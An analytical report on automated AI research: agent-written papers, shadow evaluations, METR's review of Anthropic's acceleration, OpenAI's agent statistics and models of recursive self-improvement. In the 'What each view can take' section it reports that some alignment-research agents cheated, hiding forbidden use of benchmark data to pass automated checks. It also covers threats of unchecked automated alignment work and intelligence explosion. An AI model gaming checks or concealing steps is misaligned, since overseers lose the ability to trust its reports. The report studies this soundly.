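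Five of the twelve experiments failed because the program could not fix its own coding errors. Some of those that ran were meaningless. In one, the program planned to compare four settings of a method for testing models with less computation, but left the setting at 2 throughout. It also did not rerun the standard method, so the lighter method appeared more accurate, which Beel and colleagues say is impossible. Another paper claimed an energy saving because training time had fallen from 116 seconds to 115, although memory use had gone up.

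Four of the program's seven papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The typical paper cited five sources, most of them old. Beel and colleagues compared the work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. The program's own reviewer rejected all seven papers but missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Lu and colleagues had instead found it biased towards leniency. Ten papers are too few to overturn their result, but the reviewer looks less dependable here than in its makers' tests.

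The papers still cost only $6 each in language model use, or $42 in total, and Beel and colleagues thought Sakana AI's figure of $15 per paper was realistic for more complex experiments. Each paper took about 3.5 hours of human work, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues estimated that a person would need 10 to 40 hours to produce something similar. Their test covered only one small dataset, one template and one field, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

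### A paper that passed at a workshop

Large machine-learning conferences have a main track for finished research and workshops on narrower themes. Workshop papers usually report preliminary findings, and many later become conference papers. In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers written by an improved system, The AI Scientist-v2, to an ICLR workshop that accepted 70% of submissions.

The new system needed no template. It tried several versions of an experiment in parallel, then built on the most promising one. The workshop focused on the limitations of deep learning and welcomed negative results. Its reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 papers might be by an AI system, but not which ones.

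One paper, on a training method that had failed to help, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. That put it above the average acceptance threshold and ahead of 55% of submissions, while the other two papers fell below the threshold. Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance, so the organisers never made a final decision. They could in theory have rejected it, as Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges.

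According to that announcement, people only chose the broad topic and picked three papers to submit. According to the *Nature* paper of March 2026, they also selected the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because without it the system would have produced the same three papers along with others. This is a good reason to credit the AI system with the papers. But one in three is not the system's success rate, because that figure leaves out the work people discarded.

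One acceptance out of three submissions is roughly what somewhat below-average workshop papers would achieve. If each submission had a 70% chance of acceptance, about two would get in on average, and the chance of at least one acceptance would be 97%.

Lu and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none for the main conference. They list naive ideas, faulty code, weak methods and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures. In one paper, the system credited a type of neural network invented in 1997 to the author of a 2016 textbook. They concede that the system can't yet meet the standards of top publications, or even workshop standards consistently, and that nobody knows to what extent AI can make great conceptual leaps.

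Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided hand-picking in *FARS* by keeping the failures. Their company, Analemma, gave its research system nine suggested topics and 160 graphics processors, and let it run the projects without human help. The system wrote 166 papers, and volunteers reviewed 140 of them about twice each. They found occasional strong papers, but also narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with integrity. This is a much better sample than three selected papers, but the system's makers ran the study, and two of the system's six developers are also listed as reviewers.

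### The shadow evaluation

Peer review is an unreliable standard even for human work. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted. AI-written papers add a problem because a developer can submit many of them cheaply and announce only the acceptances.

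For these reasons, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different test, the "shadow evaluation". An AI agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about controlling the personality a chatbot presents. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model learned from. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each paper's research question through agent software called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for graphics processors, and six days, including a 24-hour extension.

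The authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They were impressed by the literature reviews and by how the agents ran hundreds of hours of experiments without getting stuck. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The authors found a few minor findings interesting, but neither paper made real progress on its question.

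Both agents committed too early. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5 hours, when its first method gave some basic positive results. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments that mostly used artificial changes to the data. It then argued that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

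The agents also left much of their time and money unused. Neither spent half of its $3,000, although both could check their balances at any time. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own AI reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

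Over fifteen rounds of revision, that internal reviewer never accepted a draft. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, such as hand-picked examples, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but did not redesign the research. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendations too much weight. The agents also ignored the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without reviewing them.

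### What two cases can show

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict the results. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time, so the two rejections should not have changed the collaborators' minds much. Even a system that succeeded half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such tests.

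The logs are more informative than the scores because they show the same mistakes in different runs. To check whether OpenClaw caused these mistakes, the researchers gave the data question to another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own Codex software. It also ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. It budgeted differently but no better, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving little for the writing. Unlike the first agent, which had relied mostly on artificial changes, it did find a real dataset to work with.

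This check makes it less likely that one faulty piece of software caused the failures, but it doesn't rule out that better software would help. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions the objection that tighter controls around the model would solve some of the problems. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software, but it had little success.

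The design could also have made the agents look worse than they were. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question, which they had worked on for months while the agents had days. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found no answer, which may have pushed them towards weak negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They published the reviews and most of the agents' records so that others could check their interpretation.

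Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail at AI research in general, and the models tested are no longer the newest. Even at the time, the researchers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they say they plan to repeat shadow evaluations regularly. If the papers are similarly difficult each time, the results would begin to show how quickly agents' research judgement is improving.

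### Tasks with a clear score

Opus 4.8 did much better when software could grade its work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to build Anthropic's "automated alignment researchers". These agents looked for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering agreement with users, and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

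Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the score and the other agents' results before trying again. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, scored by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

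A perfect score is 1, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not win by doing well on a single test. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's behaviour on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times the size. For seven of the failures, the researchers collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

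The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents could try repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, along a bell curve, the best score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations too high. There were about four human ideas per failure, and the best of four scores would typically be only about 1 standard deviation too high. The result on the unseen benchmark is less open to this objection, but it compares the agents' methods with an untrained model, not with the human ideas.

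The same model failed at open-ended questions and succeeded at scored ones, probably because a score after every attempt makes up for poor judgement. An agent that can't recognise a promising idea can still try many and keep whatever works, which is affordable at about $4 an hour. In the shadow evaluation, the agents received written criticism and had to work out for themselves what to change.

This makes it risky to assume the success will extend to the rest of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard for people to check. Agents could then produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, which could lead people to trust an unsafe AI system.

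Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of AI research, using 107 scored problems from recent papers, and reports that its system beat the best published human result on 86 of them. The team's own audit reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, and found no invented references among 1,814. The claim that the system writes papers at the level of a top conference has weaker support, since it relies on AI reviewers. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, passed 72.1% of the papers and rejected those of competing systems, but it had also recommended accepting early drafts in the shadow evaluation. The 72.1% corresponds to 62 of the 86 papers on problems where the system had won, so it appears to leave out the other 21 problems.

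### Larger tests with AI judges

Later tests have also given agents more say in choosing the research question. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent received only a broad research area and produced five papers, all of which the study reports. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but judged them below the standard of a main conference and rated their novelty low. Nobody had checked these reviewers' judgments against human decisions.

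The largest test so far ran from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. People chose the broad themes and provided the computing power, and the agents chose the hypotheses and experiments. Two AI judges then compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human ones without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the average scores out of 10:

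| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The high marks for rigour are hard to trust because an AI judge may reward a careful description of an experiment without noticing that the experiment itself is wrong. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that the researchers also found that agents often overstated null results and missed errors in experimental code when reviews relied on the text alone. One laboratory started a journal in which agents reran the code, which caught mistakes that reading had missed.

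The novelty gap is small in the table but much larger by another measure. The researchers found a new method, concept or type of problem in 89% of the human papers and only 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and make minor changes to existing benchmarks. This fits the low novelty ratings in the October study, though both findings rely at least partly on AI judges.

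### What each view can take from these results

The shadow evaluation offers little support to people who see misbehaviour as a warning. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat, and agents that stop with time and money left are not seeking resources as instrumental convergence predicts. Anthropic's experiment offers stronger evidence. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, for cheating. Some agents hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data, to get their method past the automated check. A missing instruction may explain the 2024 incident, but these agents had received written rules. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the researchers detected.

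People who stress how fast these systems are improving can point to their engineering. In the 2025 test, coding errors stopped five of twelve experiments, while the 2026 agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. The comparison is rough because the later agents had a better model, better software and far more money. It also shows improvement only in carrying out research. These tests cannot show whether agents' judgement about research is improving at a similar pace, because there is no earlier shadow evaluation to compare with.

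The low novelty of the agents' work is the most useful finding for people who think the alarm goes beyond the evidence. Tests by different groups found it, including one in which the papers scored well on rigour. It supports the view that a polished paper, or even one that passes peer review, is weak evidence that a system can do original research unaided. But it doesn't show that such systems will have little effect on AI development, because people can choose the questions and give agents the parts that software can score. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score.

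## What the laboratories' own records show about faster research

Outsiders can't easily tell how much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it, because those companies decide which work to give their agents and keep most of the results private. In the autumn of 2026, two of them shared part of their records. On 6 September and 18 November, OpenAI reported on its own research staff. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, after what it called "unprecedented access" to the company's internal data.

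### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz's detailed review of the report, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, and records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, avoiding particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items entirely. Two Anthropic specialists on the subject collected much of the data and did some of the analysis. METR reached its conclusions independently but relied on Anthropic for nearly all its material.

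The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had gained 1.9 times as many points per year since October 2025 as before, so the company was making about two years of progress, at its old rate, every year. If a fixed number of points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, as in Naam's rule of thumb, a horizon that used to double every seven months would now double in less than four.

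METR gives two ranges for the acceleration. The first, 1.5 to 2.8, is a 95% confidence interval for the growth in index scores. The second is a looser judgement about Anthropic's real pace. METR's researchers write that they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report published by uncutnews.ch. METR attaches no probability to this second range, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. Over a year, Anthropic would have gained less than four months on its old schedule at 1.3 and two years at 3.

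The estimate depends heavily on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had already published lower estimates, at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in that for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer models. These models come at the end of the period, where a few high scores can change the slope of a line the most. Outsiders will be able to test them only if Anthropic releases them.

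METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that software or a language model can grade, so it could miss slower progress on messier work. Claude Opus 4.8's poor results in the shadow evaluation make this a serious possibility. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look impressive by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates have recently increased again, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models were in practice.

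### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most ordinary explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Training compute that grows at the same rate as before need not make progress accelerate. Other explanations are possible, such as Anthropic hiring better researchers or having a run of good ideas, and METR says it may have given such causes too little weight.

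METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution, Anthropic would then be working at about 1.18 times its old pace. If AI's share were only half, the figure would be 1.45. METR formally concludes only that AI is likely responsible for a majority of the present acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

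AI contributes mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work adds much less, although there were signs that it would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude can handle. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision. In its September post on the index, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and said it had used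 its own models to make the ratings.

A share of 26% is too small to explain a doubling by itself. Even if the tasks Claude led had taken people no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The actual effect would be smaller, because people still supervised those tasks. If AI has doubled the pace, most of the gain must come from help with the tasks that people still lead.

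METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What outsiders cannot check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on the removed evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

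The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. People outside the two organisations can compare the claimed growth in benchmark scores with public results, at least for released models, but they can't check how METR divided the credit between AI and other causes or how it looked for bottlenecks. Those two findings matter most for judging whether AI will keep speeding up its own development.

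Publishing all the evidence would not have ended the argument, because much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team disagreed with each other, and the estimate of a doubling is the view of most of the staff who worked on the project.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping other developers speed up is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but it doesn't rule out letting a second outside group read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful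 suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to overstate its progress, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November and investors like to hear that a company's products are improving quickly. But when METR compared the risk report that Anthropic had published in August with a private version and other internal data, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to models and let it use them for free.

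On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to its models' abilities. That analysis would be most useful if it included enough data for others to recalculate AI's share of the acceleration.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's reports mostly cover how its researchers use agents. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. Before June, agents had logged fewer workdays than people. According to iXBT, the figure for October was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, which Infobae dates to May. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from just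 over $600 in mid-August.

These figures measure effort, and an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a task alone are more informative. Between March and October, the estimated rate doubled to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and nearly tripled to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In the September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to examine records of researchers' sessions with agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If tasks with a clear outcome are also easier for agents, the success rate across all research would be lower than the reported rate.

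According to the September report, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. OpenAI also announced in the report that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the low success rates only because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't require the system to succeed most of the time.

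Success also varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The average success rate can therefore change when researchers delegate different work. According to OpenAI's September report, agents' output grew notably between January and August in technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates, which may have raised the average.

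A changing mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. By the autumn, the lowest success rate for any of the five kinds of work in the table was 25%, so no mix of them could have averaged as low as 23%. The comparison is imperfect because the table combines tasks of different lengths and leaves out some kinds of work, but it suggests that the agents themselves improved.

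They improved more at carrying out ideas than at having them. OpenAI's pre-training researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the November report, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

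These are a few people's recollections, and it is hard to assign credit for an idea that emerges in conversation. Still, the change within one team between two successive models is some of the most direct evidence so far that agents are starting to contribute ideas as well as labour. The same report includes complaints that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must check closely before they build on it.

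### Why the two companies' pictures differ

OpenAI also reported how fast its models were improving, but its figure looks much less dramatic than METR's. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since August 2025 had averaged 16.4 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 1.17 times that estimate, whereas METR found that Anthropic was improving at 1.9 times its own earlier rate.

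The two ratios have different denominators. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while the OpenAI comparison is between one company's models and the best models from any company. A company that was behind the leaders and then caught up could double its own rate without moving any faster than they did. METR was concerned that Anthropic's earlier growth was unusually slow, which would raise Anthropic's ratio but not OpenAI's.

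The baselines also cover different periods. METR's began in March 2024, six months before the first reasoning models, and Epoch AI puts progress among models without reasoning at only 6 points a year. OpenAI's baseline of 14 points a year begins with the arrival of reasoning models, so recent progress looks like less of an acceleration than it would against a baseline that included the slower period.

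OpenAI's average could also hide a recent acceleration. Agents did not overtake people in total working time until June 2026, so most of the period since August 2025 came before the heaviest use. METR's estimate, by contrast, includes models that finished training as late as October. OpenAI also cautions that its models score higher on its internal index than on Epoch AI's original, which makes the small difference between 16.4 and 14 hard to interpret.

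OpenAI's safety pause seems a less likely explanation. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company shut down part of its training system on 20 July and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It added further restrictions on 7 August. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the loss. Two weeks of disruption to one stage of training would probably have little effect on an average over more than a year.

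The companies may also really be improving at different speeds. Checking this would require both to publish scores on the same index for the same dates, and to treat unreleased models the same way. Readers could then compare each company with its own past and with the other.

The headline percentages are also hard to compare. Anthropic's 26% is the share of its research work that Claude could lead under supervision. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on tasks of a certain length that its staff chose to give to agents. If staff delegated only a tenth of their work, agents that succeeded on nearly half of that tenth would complete less than 5% of the total.

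### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

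In May, METR had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It said that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

The best-known example of that research is a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, whose summary appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

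The trial was small, and it tested tools from early 2025 on projects the participants already knew very well. It is therefore weak evidence of how much a much stronger model helps someone at Anthropic in late 2026. But it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down. Experts in economics and machine learning did no better, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

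A second METR study began in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. For the new recruits, METR (2026) estimated in February that AI cut working time by 4%, with a confidence interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. (METR reports the change in time taken, so its "speedup" is −4%.) METR thinks AI probably sped up such programmers by late 2025, but that its experiment could no longer measure by how much. People who depend heavily on AI have good reason to avoid a study that may forbid them to use it, and to withhold the tasks where it helps most. The 4% estimate may therefore leave out the largest gains, and METR was redesigning the study.

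Even an accurate twelvefold figure would not mean that research was going twelve times as fast. If AI speeds up a fraction f of someone's working time by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is 0.55 and s is 12, the overall speedup is 2.02, so a person who does 55% of their work twelve times as fast finishes all of it only about twice as fast.

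| Share of work done 12 times as fast | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 55% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 7.7 |

In the 55% case, the part that AI didn't speed up takes 91% of the remaining working time. Making AI infinitely fast at its share would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.0 to 2.2. In the September report, OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its own researchers' effort and become the main limit on progress.

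This calculation shows how the staff's answers and METR's estimate could both be roughly right, if people were thinking mainly of the tasks on which AI helps most. Nobody has published the share of work those answers covered, so we don't know whether this is what happened. Faster work also doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Redwood Research thought an uplift of a little over five would double the pace of progress, but Anthropic's staff reported more than twice that uplift.

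Measuring output avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure and concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The reasoning allows for code being only part of research. For example, if output grew with the square root of the amount of code while everything else stayed the same, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the output.

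Kwa's conclusion assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is as good and as concise as one written before 2025. This may be false, because agents can easily produce long-winded code. Others at METR disagreed with his modelling, and he disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. His argument is useful to consider alongside METR's trials, as a contrast to them, because it suggests that a doubling of researchers' output is plausible, although it can't confirm that this has happened.

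OpenAI instead asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person with agents does the work of about 1.7 people, which is far below twelve. Some of the difference may be because staff imagined falling back on older AI tools rather than having none. The companies and models were also different. But asking people what they would give up makes them consider all of their team's work, including the parts where agents don't help, though the question is still hypothetical.

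### Who changed their forecasts

METR's own researchers were among those surprised by the findings. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because discoveries tend to get harder over time and progress depends heavily on computing power. Something else would have had to grow remarkably fast to make up for both. After seeing Anthropic's records, most of the project's staff came to believe the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

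According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR's 1.9 measures the same thing, the increase over the old pace was three to six times what he had forecast. He could still be right, because the top of his range is also the lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it.

Others gave their current views. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Kokotajlo returned to 2027 as the likely year of an intelligence explosion, and Christiano warned of disaster within six months. We can tell how far someone's view has moved only if they also gave an estimate beforehand.

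Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of these people should have changed their views earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and Anthropic had published its estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 before METR's report. In his view, anyone who changed their views substantially in November was probably right to do so, but was also correcting an earlier mistake.

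He is right about people who had seen those estimates and ignored them, but his complaint is less fair to those who had good reason to discount the companies' claims and did so. The companies had a commercial interest in looking fast, and some of their evidence came from the kind of survey that METR had found unreliable. A similar number from outside investigators with access to the data is new information, though readers must take much of it on trust.

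Mowshowitz also objects to people who now treat 2027 as settled, but his summary of METR's report needs similar caution. He writes that the doubling puts events several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a "naive extrapolation" gives less than a year until AI can improve itself without people.

Anthropic's automation figures show the weakness of such extrapolations. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended them to predict that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If the share Claude led was 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, a straight line through those two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 95% by March 2027. The two curves' dates for near-complete automation differ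 by most of a year, and neither curve allows for the possibility that the remaining tasks are much harder than the ones Claude already leads.

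## Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but this could be a one-time gain, like that of a factory that buys faster machines. In an intelligence explosion, each gain in speed would cause the next, even if the company stopped adding researchers and chips.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a burst of progress could end. First, the room for improvement may be small. If a company's software already gets half of the performance its chips can deliver, AI can at most double it. Second, AI may speed up only part of the work. If two steps of training each account for half the cost and AI can make only one of them cheaper, training will still cost at least half as much as before.

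A measured speed-up can't by itself show whether progress is feeding on itself, and finding out requires a model of the feedback loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that progress can be fast without being self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying loop can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

### The standard growth model

Economists have adapted a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

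growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is AI capability, which most of these studies measure as efficiency, or how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to effort and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

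If R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. Companies have avoided this by hiring more people and buying more chips. AI offers another way, because more efficient methods let the same chips run more AI researchers. If AI does all the research, R doubles whenever A doubles, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth then accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the two values are swapped, each takes about 15% more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

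| Doubling | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 6th | 6 months | 24 months |
| 11th | 3 months | 48 months |

Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take just under six years in the first case and about twenty in the second. The first case starts slowly, but its doubling times shrink so fast that they total only 7.7 years, at which point A becomes infinite.

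In the same model, a one-off boost to research effort speeds up growth only temporarily. If effort doubles once and then grows as before, a λ of 0.8 makes the growth rate jump by 74%, and the rate then gradually returns to its old level as new ideas get harder to find. AI stays ahead of its old schedule, but only by a fixed factor.

Nobody expects A to become infinite, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that even heading towards infinity is harder than the formula implies. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a company needs time to train a model, do research with it and then train a successor. If a generation always takes three months, there can be only four a year, and a finite number of finite improvements never reaches infinity. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each generation improved on the last by a larger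 factor than the one before. Even without infinite growth, a few very large improvements could matter as much to the world as a curve that goes vertical.

Ord also notes that the formula may understate what is possible. When A measures efficiency, a rise in A means more AI researchers of the same ability, but real systems could also become more capable.

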